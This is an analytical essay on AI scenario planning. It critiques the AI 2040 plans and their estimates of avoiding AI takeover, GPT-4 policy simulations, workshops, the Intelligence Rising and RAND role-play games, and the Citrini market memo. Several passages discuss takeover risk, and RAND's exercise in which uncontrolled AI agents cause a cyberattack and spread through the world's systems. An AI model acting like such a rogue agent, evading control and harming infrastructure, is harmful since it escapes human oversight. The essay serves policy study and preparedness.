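
The extra detail could help Plan A, because its authors had a year to find and repair its problems, as they did with verification, and nobody did the same for Plan B. It could also hurt Plan A, because it gives critics far more to object to. A reader can dispute where Plan A puts the data centres, while a short account of Plan S leaves such questions open.

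For Plans A and D, the difference in length probably doesn't matter much. Plan D relies on *AI 2027*, which is also a long scenario, although it has AI research automated in 2027 instead of 2030. The authors' estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover also don't overlap, ranging from 70% to 81% for Plan A and from 10% to 55% for Plan D. But the authors are all on one team, which spent a year writing Plan A, and they may have talked one another into similar numbers for it.

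The comparison is much less fair to Plan S. The authors are sympathetic to it and think it might be better than Plan A, but it's the only one of the five without an estimate, so readers can't calculate the benefit of promoting it as they can for the other plans. For example, suppose a campaign could move one percentage point of probability from Plan D to another plan. Moving it to Plan A would raise the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.01 × (72 − 25) = 0.47 points, and moving it to Plan C would raise it by 0.15 points, so Plan C would have to be about three times as easy to promote to be an equally good cause.

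The authors prefer Plan A mainly because they think a shutdown deal would probably collapse within a decade or so. This argument depends on the annual risk of breakdown. A deal with a 5% risk each year has about a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting twenty. With a 2% risk each year, the chance of lasting twenty years is 67%. The authors grant that Plan S is simpler and harder to bungle. If that lowered its annual risk to 2%, compared with 5% for Plan A, a twenty-year halt would be more likely to hold than a ten-year Plan A. In Alexander's examples from arms control, the START treaties between the US and Russia lasted for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years.

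A full scenario for Plan S might show whether simplicity makes a deal more stable, for example by laying out who would want to break it and when. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, asks for one in *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a post published the day after the project's scenario. He also wants scenarios for an international research project modelled on CERN (the European particle physics laboratory), for limits on countries' stocks of AI chips, and for a version of Plan A that begins with American regulation. He says nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal in nearly as much depth, so the trade-offs are hard to judge.

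### Selective optimism

Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan as it was being written, called it selectively optimistic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Ngo complained that readers can't tell which events are goals and which are included for realism, and many other readers had the same trouble. Larsen points to a supplement that separates the two. Mowshowitz adds that a story has to follow one path, and that never telling stories would be far worse.

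Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, made a related criticism. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) quotes him as saying that *AI 2040* blends description, prediction and recommendation into one story, and that its detail can create a false sense of coherence. He also thinks it's easy to design a scenario that quietly favours a particular outcome. The response agrees that events will never follow Plan A exactly and defends the exercise as planning.

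The scenario constantly mixes predictions and recommendations over its 90 pages. In 2032, for example, the economy grows by about 50%, which is a prediction, and the government pays every American adult a dividend from fees on computing power and robots, which is a recommendation. This problem would have been easier to see and fix in a shorter scenario. A one-page version could have labeled each sentence as a prediction or a recommendation.

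The growth figure also shows how readers get stuck on details. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubted that any realistic scenario could include such growth. Mowshowitz also finds the economics too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. If he's right, including the figure invited an unnecessary dispute, because the main recommendation doesn't depend on such fast growth.

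Ngo suggested removing the dates so that readers would concentrate on the policies. Mowshowitz replied that critics would then have complained about the missing dates. Readers could still have seen the verification problem without dates, since it concerned only the order of events. But the most detailed criticism of Plan A depends on how many years pass before the deal breaks down.

### Too many unlikely steps

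Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, said he first thought Plan A needed too many unlikely things to go right. He then decided that this reflected how hard the problem is, and that Plan A was the best plan available. Mowshowitz answers the objection by saying that any plan to change the world has to make unlikely things happen, though a good one shouldn't rely on too many.

This is a fair reply about steps that someone can choose to take. A president who wants the deal can propose it, however unlikely that looks today. The reply is less convincing about outcomes that depend on others, such as whether China consents or whether the deal survives several changes of leadership. Some critics expect China to reject any deal that preserves an American lead and the US to reject any deal that doesn't. Mowshowitz thinks that, if so, there may be no deal both would accept.

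A list of five or six steps would have exposed this weakness at least as well as the full story, and probably better, because readers can count the steps. But a list makes every step look essential. Co-author Ryan Greenblatt argues that a partial or badly executed version of Plan A would still help, and the story's detail gives readers some way to check this. In the scenario, for instance, AI companies resume training more capable models in January 2030, once governments trust the protections against model theft. Larsen says the date isn't essential, because governments could wait, but the plan does need them to agree eventually on whether they can prevent theft.

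### Unused computing power

Plan A holds back advances in AI software from about 2030 but lets the stock of AI chips keep growing. Tom Davidson compares the extra chips to dry wood piling up in a city threatened by fire. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a takeoff about five times as fast. If the deal broke down, a takeoff that would originally have lasted a year would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (5² = 25 times as fast) and about 14 hours in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times as fast).

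These figures are sensitive to the estimate of five. Larsen gives a central estimate of six, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 3.5 and 8. If the same factor applied to every tenfold increase, that range would give times of six days to a month in 2033, and two hours to two and a half days in 2040. Governments would have little time to react in any of these cases.

A short sketch of what happens if the deal fails after software has paused and hardware has kept growing could easily have exposed this danger. The authors already knew about the problem, and Davidson had also raised it in comments on a draft. The authors propose that each side should be able to destroy the other's new data centres. The US would build its centres in Mongolia and China would build its centres in Canada, so that each could strike the other's centres without attacking its homeland. In the interview,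 Kokotajlo said the aim is to return everyone to roughly where they were before the deal.

Davidson's objections to this answer would have been much harder to find in a sketch. He doubts that either side could detect cheating and destroy the data centres quickly enough, but his greatest worry is whether they would choose to. The fear of retaliation, which stops countries from attacking under nuclear deterrence, would here discourage China from punishing an American violation, since the US would then destroy China's data centres too. The attacker would also have to destroy factories and robots, because they could quickly replace the data centres.

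The figures in *AI 2040* show how weak China's incentive would be. In 2040 China has 20% of the world's computing power and the US has 35%. If both sides destroyed the new data centres, only chips stored since before the deal would remain, of which China has 8% and the US has 80%. China would go from having more than half as much computing power as the US to having a tenth as much. Scenario scrutiny is meant to catch ignored incentives like this one, and an outsider caught it because *AI 2040* was worked out in detail.

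Forethought proposes the reverse policy of freezing hardware and letting software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could add chips later, whereas destroying chips they already had would be much harder. The drawbacks are that new software is easier to steal and that AI that improves through software may be harder to oversee. Davidson isn't sure which policy is safer overall. Larsen has suggested writing a version of Plan A that relies mainly on limiting computing power.

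### Gaps that a year of writing left

*AI 2040* is long but still omits something fairly basic. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that either country can destroy the other's most valuable investments, but the plan has no procedure for settling a disagreement before that happens. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and thought even their loose arrangement was an improvement. A one-page sketch would have been enough to expose the gap if someone had asked what happens when one country suspects the other.

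The team also reconsidered the order of the opening steps soon after publication. In the scenario, serious American regulation comes after the international agreement. According to Hamamoto, the team was suggesting by 5 August that it might be better to begin with domestic rules and then extend them to other countries. Kokotajlo now favours this order, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow Chinese progress too. Writing a half-page sketch of each order could have led the team to consider the question before it wrote a story covering several years based on one of them.

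### A law added to 117 short stories

Language models can write many short scenarios, which makes another kind of policy test possible. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) had GPT-4 write stories of roughly 300 words about harm from AI in the news media, set in the US in 2029. They then gave it the text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to disclose some AI-generated content, and told it to rewrite each story as if the law were in force.

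The researchers started with 50 types of harm and asked for three pairs of stories about each. They dropped 11 types because GPT-4 kept writing about something else, which left 117 pairs. Six people rated each pair, with half of them reading the original first and half the rewritten version. In total, 234 Americans rated three pairs each on scales from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Average without the law | Change with the law |
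|---|---|---|
| Severity of the harm | 3.66 | −0.38 |
| Number of people affected | 3.79 | −0.23 |
| Focus on vulnerable groups | 3.06 | −0.13 |
| Plausibility | 3.94 | −0.03 |

Severity fell most for copyright problems (0.89), followed by loss of personal autonomy (0.72) and harm to journalists' jobs (0.63). It did not change significantly for education, security or social cohesion. Readers rated the stories about equally plausible with and without the law, so these ratings do little to help a policymaker judge which version is closer to what would happen.

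The ratings depend on how GPT-4 portrayed people's responses to the law. In one story, a reader called Mary feels trapped by partisan AI-written news. In the rewritten version, she sees the labels, starts to question what she reads and looks for opposing articles by human writers. The average severity rating fell from 4.67 to 2.67. If Mary had ignored the labels, as many people might, the law would not have helped her.

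GPT-4 also got the law wrong in at least one story, in which a journalism graduate called Emily trusts articles labelled as AI-generated because she knows people have reviewed them. Under Article 50, publishers don't have to label AI-written text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, so a label is more likely to mean that nobody has checked the article. People who rated this pair were therefore judging the effects of a rule that isn't in Article 50.

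The study also lacked a comparison that would separate the law's effect from the effect of rewriting. GPT-4 might soften any story when told to revise it in light of new legislation. The researchers could have checked this by having it rewrite some stories with an irrelevant law, such as one about food labels, and seeing whether severity fell by a similar amount. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the stories mostly assume effective enforcement, which makes the law look better than it might in practice.

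GPT-4 kept returning to familiar subjects when the researchers didn't specify them. When they asked for ten stories about harm to well-being, nine concerned mental health and none concerned physical injury, so they gave it a list of specific harms that people had drawn up in earlier research. Anyone who uses a language model to save effort in writing scenarios would probably need a similar list. Without one, a hundred sketches might cover only a few ideas.

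The ratings cost about $760 in payments to participants, far less than a year of a research team's time. Barnett and colleagues suggest using such results to decide which effects of a law deserve a proper trial. For example, the severity rating for media fatigue, the weariness people feel at having too much news, rose by 0.22 with the law, perhaps because labels give tired readers one more thing to think about. That figure is based on only 18 pairs of ratings, so the increase may be due to chance, but officials could test the labels on readers before making them compulsory.

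## Workshops and role-play exercises, full and shortened

Few organisations can spend a year writing a scenario as detailed as *AI 2040*. Companies and governments more often bring people together for a day or two to build scenarios or role-play a crisis. Some organisers have cut these sessions to a few hours, and others have handed most of the writing to AI. It's hard to tell whether the short versions work as well, partly because the evidence for the long ones is poor.

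### What the reviews counted

Few studies test whether scenario planning works, although there are enough reviews of the method that Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette published a review of reviews in the journal *Futures* in 2023. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies that evaluated scenarios and still reported a shortage of research on their influence. In *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, Frith and Tapinos (2020) found that most of the literature consists of instructions for scenario planning and claims that it helps, rarely with robust evidence for the recommended features.

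Much of the evidence also comes from people describing their own projects. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, considered these accounts highly relevant to practice but often biased and not very rigorous. A consultant who hopes to run another workshop has a reason to report that the last one went well. Participants' reports are only a little better, since people who have spent two days at a workshop may be reluctant to say it was a waste of time.

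Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing papers and classified them by aim and by how much influence participants had. Neither of their research questions concerned effectiveness. The most common aim, in 22 papers, was to find out what the people affected by a technology need or value. Anticipating threats was the main aim of only ten. One participant in a study of AI harms called the process "the next leap from impact or risk assessments", but this praise doesn't show that the process found harms other methods would have missed.

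In 21 of the papers, participants only rated or commented on scenarios, and in 19 of those papers experts alone had written the scenarios. Many participants in scenario research therefore react to scenarios they didn't help write, and the same is often true in shortened exercises.

### Seven prompts

The OECD's *Instant Scenarios* explains how two staff members used a language model to create scenarios for strategy meetings when they had almost no time to prepare. One was working on a communications strategy, and the other was planning research with a partner that faced political change.

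They began without AI. They decided what the scenarios were for, then listed their own objectives, the people and organisations they dealt with, and outside factors such as elections and cybersecurity. This took about half the time they had. A full project would then have spent weeks finding out how those factors might change and writing stories about the results. They replaced these steps with seven prompts, which asked the model to:

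1. Read the description of the organisation and its surroundings.
2. List the organisation's most important objectives.
3. List changes among the people it deals with that could disrupt those objectives.
4. List the most surprising and important outside changes that could do so.
5. Combine these changes into four contrasting stories.
6. Write two questions that each story raises for today's strategy.
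7. Put everything in a table, with the opportunities and threats in each story.

The user corrects each answer before giving the next prompt, so the stories concern the user's own situation. This makes the method closer to writing scenarios with a very fast assistant than to using a ready-made set.

The main omission is a search for evidence that the world is changing in ways the user hadn't noticed. Users can add their own forecasts and early warning signs at the third and fourth steps. Otherwise, every change in the stories comes from what they already listed or from the model's general knowledge. Asking the model for surprising changes may not help much, since GPT-4 kept returning to familiar subjects when Barnett's team let it choose.

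The OECD article calls its techniques "experimental and unproven" and recommends them only to people who already know how to build scenarios. It says the results are adequate for informal discussion among critical colleagues, but not for official publications without a thorough review. It doesn't compare the quick scenarios with ones made the slow way, or say whether the quick ones changed anything at either meeting. Its strongest claim is that the authors could use scenarios in situations where they would normally have had none. For those situations, the fair comparison is between a meeting with a rough scenario and an ordinary meeting without one.

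### Challenging the ghost scenario

*A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight* (Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, December 2025) keeps the workshop but reduces the number of subjects it covers. The process starts with the "ghost scenario", the future that a company's current strategy assumes. Planners list its assumptions, senior managers choose a few that matter, and the team builds scenarios that contradict them. The ghost scenario is itself a partial scenario, because usually nobody has written down or connected its assumptions.

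Two companies tried it, and a manager from each is among the article's four authors. Fazer, a Finnish food company, had previously asked what would happen if its sales fell by 10% or more, or if its profit margins dropped sharply. These one-line scenarios described a bad result without a cause, and they didn't broaden anyone's thinking. The strategy team then interviewed senior managers and found 15 assumptions that every manager said the business held, many of them about raw materials. In March 2024, 20 senior staff spent two days working on eight of these. A month later, the team had about six scenarios and dropped a few that added little.

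One of the remaining scenarios described a future in which climate change damages the crops Fazer depends on and attempts to prevent this fail. Fazer had mostly treated climate change as a problem to solve by cutting emissions. The scenario made its managers consider what would happen to their suppliers, and the work included projections of where crops could grow in future.

Unum, a British provider of employee benefits, began its scenario work in January 2025 and needed the scenarios by mid-March to test a strategy that was going to its board in May. Staff used AI to find sources on 15 topics, then read the sources themselves. At a one-day workshop in February, groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI creates skilled jobs or that it displaces workers on a large scale. Each group worked out a sequence of events that could lead to a given set of outcomes by 2040. The team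 ended up with the ghost scenario and three alternatives, which differed in how AI affected the demand for workers and how far the government intervened. The team then used AI to turn all four into narratives and three-minute videos.

| | Instant Scenarios | Fazer | Unum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to produce scenarios | Minutes, after the users' own preparation | About two months | About two and a half months |
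| Workshop | None | Two days, 20 people | One day |
| Who thought of the changes | AI, with the user's corrections | Staff, with help from AI | Staff, with sources found by AI |
| Outside check | None | Experts reviewed the descriptions | Staff read the original sources |

Ramirez and colleagues say that useful results can otherwise take six months or more. They estimate that AI cut the time spent producing the narratives and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum, but that production is only one step in the process. If it made up a fifth of the work, halving it would save 10% of the total time. If the whole process was two or three times as fast, most of the time saved must have come from elsewhere, probably from examining fewer assumptions.

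There is little evidence that quality held up. Both companies considered the results good enough to show to senior managers, but neither built a second set of scenarios the slow way, and nobody independent compared the two methods. The faster method may also make futures seem more likely than they are. Fazer asked the AI to make its 200- to 300-word descriptions "more captivating", and experiments suggest that people overestimate the likelihood of futures that are easy to imagine. Fazer also asked for reasons why each future might not be plausible, which is an easy safeguard.

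Focusing on the ghost scenario could leave gaps. The method is good for challenging assumptions that managers know they hold, or at least recognise on a list, but an assumption so obvious that nobody mentions it in an interview won't be listed. Unum's team took its assumptions from a survey and interviews with its own executives, though it also invited outsiders to the workshop, including a recent former executive of a close competitor.

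### Using scenarios that somebody else built

According to the OECD article, scenarios made by people are particularly valuable when making them helps participants think. Unum's workshop shows how this could work. To connect AI to large-scale job losses by 2040, a group has to decide which jobs go first, why employers don't retrain people, and what the government does in response. Its members then know which step was hardest to believe. An executive who watches the three-minute video sees a finished sequence and may not notice that step.

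But a long process doesn't solve this problem for the people who make the decisions. Unum's executives contributed their assumptions and later saw the finished scenarios, but other staff did most of the building. In the transport workshops run by Phadnis and Caplice, experts also received finished scenarios, and many changed their recommendations. So people can learn from scenarios they didn't build. Neither the OECD nor the two companies tested whether people learn more by building the scenarios themselves.

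A company could fairly easily test whether managers write better strategies after building scenarios themselves or after receiving finished ones. It could divide 40 managers at random into two groups and give each group two days. One group would build scenarios on the first day and revise its strategy on the second. The other would receive finished scenarios and spend both days on strategy. Outsiders who didn't know which group had written which strategy would then judge how well each would work in futures that neither group had seen.

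The result might depend on how the second group used its extra day. Fazer found that managers easily put scenarios aside unless the company made them part of its existing strategy process, so it required each business to outline the key issues it would face in each scenario. If a faster method leaves more time for this kind of work, the company could gain more from using the scenarios than it loses by not building them.

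### A session of Intelligence Rising

Role-play is another way to finish a partial scenario. Organisers supply an opening situation and some rules, and the players' decisions supply much of the rest. For the Larkfield story, the organisers could stop at the branch point in September 2028 and have one player act as Larkfield's board, another run Tarn, and a third act as the government. In the written version, one author decided what all of them did.

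Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe the early versions of Intelligence Rising, the best-known game of this kind about AI. They had tested it at more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. In the free-form version, players chose their own roles, such as a president or the head of a technology company. Each turn covered one or two years and went roughly like this:

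1. The players negotiate with one another.
2. They choose secret actions, such as spying on a rival or starting a hidden research project.
3. They choose public actions, such as a new law or a product launch.
4. The facilitator decides what happens, sometimes with the help of random numbers, and describes the new state of the world.

Each game lasted four to eight turns, which represented 4 to 16 years. In one game, three players acted as the presidents of the US, China and the EU. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, and most people were fairly content because of a universal basic income. China was about to send 10,000 people to live on Mars. AGI reportedly existed, and sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%.

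The designers also wrote a more structured version for eight players, who form teams of two representing the US government, the Chinese government, Google's parent company Alphabet, and the Chinese company Tencent. A chart shows which technologies a team must develop before it can attempt others. Each team has a limited supply of AI "talent" to divide among its projects, and players roll one die for each unit they assign. A "world chaos" score reflects AI's harmful side effects.

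Players should pursue their character's goals within realistic limits, but about one action in ten should be something they think has only a 10% chance of happening. This is a good answer to the complaint that written scenarios contain too few surprises.

Afterwards, the facilitator reveals anything still secret, and the players discuss what surprised them and which results they disagree with. The outcomes in the free-form version depended heavily on the facilitator's view of how the world works, so a transcript of the game is much less useful without the players' objections.

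### Lessons from 43 games

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over about four years. They report that races to develop AI were destabilising and that the interests of companies and governments were hard to reconcile. Players often negotiated international agreements but found it hard to make them robust. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

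Some of these lessons follow partly from the rules. The structured version makes talent scarce to create competition between players and includes a score for instability, so calm races would be surprising. The agreements are more informative, because players reached them even though the rules encouraged rivalry.

The number of games also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Like the predictions in *AI 2027*, the games weren't independent, because they shared rules and facilitators. If the correlation between any two games were 0.2, the 43 games would be about as informative as five independent ones. A mistake in the rules would affect every game, so playing more games with the same rules wouldn't reveal it.

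Realism matters less in a training exercise. Players learn something useful when they watch an agreement collapse because nobody could verify it, even if real agreements turn out to be more durable. Avin and colleagues reported that most early players wanted to play again, which is a good sign for teaching but doesn't show that the game's futures were realistic.

### The exercises behind *AI 2027*

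*AI 2027* has only two endings, so most of what happened in the role-play exercises behind it can't have gone into the story directly. The exercises were probably more useful for suggesting how a government or company might react at a particular moment, and the writers could accept or ignore these ideas in the full scenario. The story's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well the exercises predicted events.

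The AI Futures Project has continued to run such exercises, which can take more than six hours. One player who had also played a similar 90-minute game thought the two were about equally instructive. This is only one person's impression, but direct comparisons of long and short AI exercises are rare. In both games, the player wished the game master had more time to work out realistic responses to creative strategies. A longer session doesn't necessarily solve this, because players also use the extra time to think of more strategies.

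The choice of characters can restrict a game's story as much as the time limit does. In one AI wargame, between one and four characters represented all the world's AI systems. A critic thought this left out most of the variety in goals that real systems would have. A defender replied that the huge number of AIs running in one company's data centres would all have essentially the same instructions. Either view could be right, but the organisers had to choose between them before play began. A game with a single AI character can't show AIs with different goals turning against each other.

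### RAND's two-hour crises

RAND's AI exercises are shorter and leave less of the plot to the players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Ten to 16 players act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack hits the country and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set about a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents caused it and are spreading through the world's computer systems for unknown reasons. After each turn, the players recommend a response.

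| | Intelligence Rising, free-form version | Robot Insurgency |
|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 4 to 16 years | About a week |
| Turns | 4 to 8 | 2 |
| Who decides what happens next | The facilitator, based on the players' actions | RAND, before the session |
| What the players supply | Much of the plot | Their response to a crisis |

Players need no preparation, and a session takes two hours. RAND chose this format so it could repeat the exercise with many kinds of people. It wanted to learn what information officials would seek in such a crisis, what capabilities they would wish they had, and which plans they would need ready.

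The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, so they considered it essential to identify the attacker quickly. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, a way to analyse AI systems at short notice, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines.

Players wanted to know who the attacker was, which is unsurprising because RAND had deliberately hidden it. A more useful finding is that their responses conflicted with each other, so a government can't simply start all of them while it waits for proof. Many players also thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible. That judgement depended on how far the AI had already spread in RAND's script, so it is better evidence for the value of acting early than for the likelihood of such a disaster.

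*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safeguards.

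The second turn took away the government's main advantage, its influence over FlowGPT's developer. If the exercise had stopped after the first turn, a plan that relied on pressing the developer might have looked good. Two paragraphs of text could have made the same point, but the discussion also showed how officials might behave. Participants had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to one. Having that debate in an exercise gives officials a good reason to settle the threshold before a real attack. Participants also faced the political damage of acting against a company that their own government had funded.

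Short exercises take little of players' time. A two-hour Robot Insurgency session with 16 players takes 32 person-hours, compared with 96 for a six-hour game of the same size. These figures exclude the organisers' work. In a proposal, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that two people could analyse and write up one AI scenario in about a month, for roughly $16,000 in salaries. It argued that simulations, unlike reports, test how well teams and leaders work under pressure.

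### Are the players' choices realistic?

The main argument for role-play is that each player pursues one set of goals against people who want something else. A lone writer has to imagine every side and may give them all the same habits of thought. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both did very badly when they tried to imagine themselves in someone else's position. When people took on the roles and interacted, their group decisions matched the real decisions much more often.

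This is good evidence that interaction helps, but those conflicts were easier to re-create than the future of AI. Researchers already knew the real decisions and could compare the players' choices with them. A game that covers ten years is also accurate only if many decisions in a row are right. If each of eight turns had an 80% chance of matching reality, all eight would match only about 17% of the time. Role-play is therefore a more convincing guide to the next move in a crisis than to the state of the world a decade later, which favours short exercises with a detailed opening.

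A player's role also changes what they believe. In another study that Avin and colleagues cite, people with the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they played. This may be realistic if the aim is to learn how a defence minister would react, since real ministers probably have the same bias, but it is a problem if the organisers want to know whether the minister's fears are justified.

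Players never have quite the same incentives as the people they represent. Someone playing a president can launch a missile strike without having to worry about an election, a party or a reputation. Experienced officials may remember some of these pressures and take them into account, and RAND chooses its players partly for their institutional experience. But such players may not know what an AI system can do, so they depend on the organisers to tell them. RAND's organisers brief the players on the crisis, so an error in the briefing could lead every expert in the room to the same wrong conclusion.

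Organisers can measure the influence of the opening situation by changing one detail and leaving everything else the same. For example, Tarn could be six months behind in half of the Larkfield games and two years behind in the other half. If the board halted its research in two of six games when Tarn was close and in five of six when it was far behind, the result would only weakly suggest that the detail matters, because a difference at least that large in the same direction would arise about 12% of the time even if the detail had no effect. Doubling the number of games to 24, with the same proportions, would lower that figure to about 2%, but would take 48 hours of play in a two-hour format and 144 hours in a six-hour one.

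## What published scenarios do to their readers

An exercise affects its participants, but a published scenario can reach millions of people who know little about how it was written. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website within a few weeks of its release in April 2025, and team members gave talks at Harvard, OpenAI and the Federation of American Scientists. In their introduction to an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) put the scenario's readership in the millions. US Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it, and Senator Bernie Sanders has interviewed Kokotajlo.

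This is good evidence that *AI 2027* got attention, but it doesn't show that the scenario changed any policy. Vance and Sanders may have held the same views before and after. It would be evidence of influence if an official named the scenario as a reason for a decision, or if a bill changed after its sponsor read the scenario.

Few readers wrote scenarios of their own, which was the response the team most wanted. The team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun in the jasmi.news interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that about 15 people entered and that most of the entries were of very low quality.

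### The year in the title

Some readers of *AI 2027* took 2027 to be its authors' median date for AGI, when it was only their most likely year. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, *AI 2027* added a note to its website "to prevent misunderstandings". The note says that the authors' medians were somewhat later and that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive.

Nobody seems to have measured how common the mistake was. Kokotajlo told Sun in mid-2025 that people sometimes thought the team was more confident than it was, but that most didn't. The team also contributed to the confusion. Although Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", Kokotajlo predicted in a New York Times column, reprinted as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), that AI would be better than humans at everything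 "by the end of 2027 or so". Douthat then introduced him to listeners by saying he had forecast that "some kind of machine god" might arrive by 2027.

An explanation of the difference appeared soon after publication, but a reader who saw only the title wouldn't have known about it. Even this very detailed scenario left out a number its readers needed, the median date, which would have taken one line to give.

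### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research, an investment research firm with a popular newsletter, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on Sunday 22 February 2026. In the preface, Citrini (2026) called it "a scenario, not a prediction". The rest is written as a memo dated 30 June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak.

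The scenario's crisis begins when companies replace office workers with AI agents. In one example, a company cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Dismissed workers spend less, so other companies lose sales, cut their own staff and buy more AI. White-collar workers hold half of all jobs and account for about three quarters of discretionary spending, so the damage spreads to lenders and threatens the mortgage market. *'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes "ghost GDP" as output that AI adds to the national accounts but that never circulates through the economy, because machines don't buy anything.

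This is a partial scenario by the standards of *AI 2027*. It mainly covers the American economy, follows one path, and stops before anyone knows whether the mortgage market will collapse or Congress will act. Within that scope it is extremely precise, with invented Bloomberg headlines about real companies. In one, dated October 2026, the software company ServiceNow cuts 15% of its staff.

### What moved the market

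Share prices fell the next day. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 lost 1%, the Dow Jones Industrial Average 1.7% and the Nasdaq composite 1.1%, with some of the worst losses among software and cybersecurity companies. But investors had other news to consider:

- President Trump had said on Saturday that he would raise a temporary tariff on other countries from 10% to 15%, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). He had announced the 10% rate only the day before, after a Supreme Court ruling.
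- IBM fell 13% after Anthropic described new programming abilities in its product Claude Code. Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no “Liberation Day” from tariffs or AI risk* relayed this from the broadcaster CNBC, which also reported that people on trading floors were citing Citrini's memo as a factor.
- Another new Anthropic tool, which looks for security flaws in software, had weighed on cybersecurity shares. CrowdStrike fell nearly 10%.

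Market commentators disagreed about how much the memo contributed to the selling. DePorre (2026) called it the primary reason. A writer at TheStreet Pro blamed fears about AI more generally, and noted that the financial media had spent most of the day blaming tariffs. Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market’s Malign Mood*, wrote only that the memo was "said to be" the proximate cause. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that a piece of fiction might, for the first time, have helped cause a market fall.

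Bloomberg's cautious wording fits the evidence best. The S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose, although both the memo and the tariff had been public since the weekend. Traders passed the memo around during the day, which could explain the delay, but so could the news about Anthropic. Similar fears had also moved prices before the memo existed. On 12 February, the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as investors sold shares in companies that AI might harm (Fortune, 2026). Another alarming essay, published early that month by the AI executive Matt Shumer, had 85 million views on X by the end of February (Fortune, 2026).

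A better test would compare the hourly share prices of the companies Citrini named with those of similar companies it didn't name. If the named companies' shares fell further as the memo spread, that would be reasonable evidence that the memo affected those shares, though not that it affected the whole market.

Even if the memo had caused the entire fall, this wouldn't show that investors mistook it for a prediction. They could have accepted Citrini's disclaimer completely and still had a reason to sell if the memo made its scenario seem slightly more likely. In the scenario, the S&P 500 falls 38% from a peak near 8,000 to about 4,960, which is 28% below its level before the Monday fall. An investor who had expected no change, and who now thought this outcome four percentage points more likely, would value shares about 1% lower (0.04 × 28% ≈ 1.1%).

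### How economists answered

Within four days, the trading firm Citadel Securities had published a rebuttal by Frank Flight. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises its arguments. Job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before. New technologies usually spread slowly at first and level off later. Replacing office workers would also take far more computing power, and its price might rise until people were cheaper for some tasks, which would slow a process that Citrini had described as having nothing to slow it.

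The job advertisement figure is weak evidence against the scenario, because Citrini dated the sharp fall in software advertisements to November and December 2026. Flight also mocked the idea of inferring job losses "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario, though Citrini had claimed no such certainty. So even a professional critic partly treated the memo as a forecast.

Flight's best argument is that the money that companies save on wages doesn't disappear. In Citrini's example, the company pays its staff $30 million less. Half of that goes to AI suppliers, and the other half becomes profit or lower prices. If the dismissed workers would have spent 90% of the $30 million, they would have spent $27 million. Total spending doesn't change if the new recipients also spend 90%, but it falls by $12 million if they spend half. The scenario therefore depends on how much the recipients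 spend or invest, and on whether governments make up the difference. The fact that machines buy nothing doesn't show that spending will fall, because their owners buy things. But Flight goes too far when he argues that the scenario requires owners to spend none of their gains. Spending would fall if they spent less than the workers had, though perhaps not by enough to cause a crisis.

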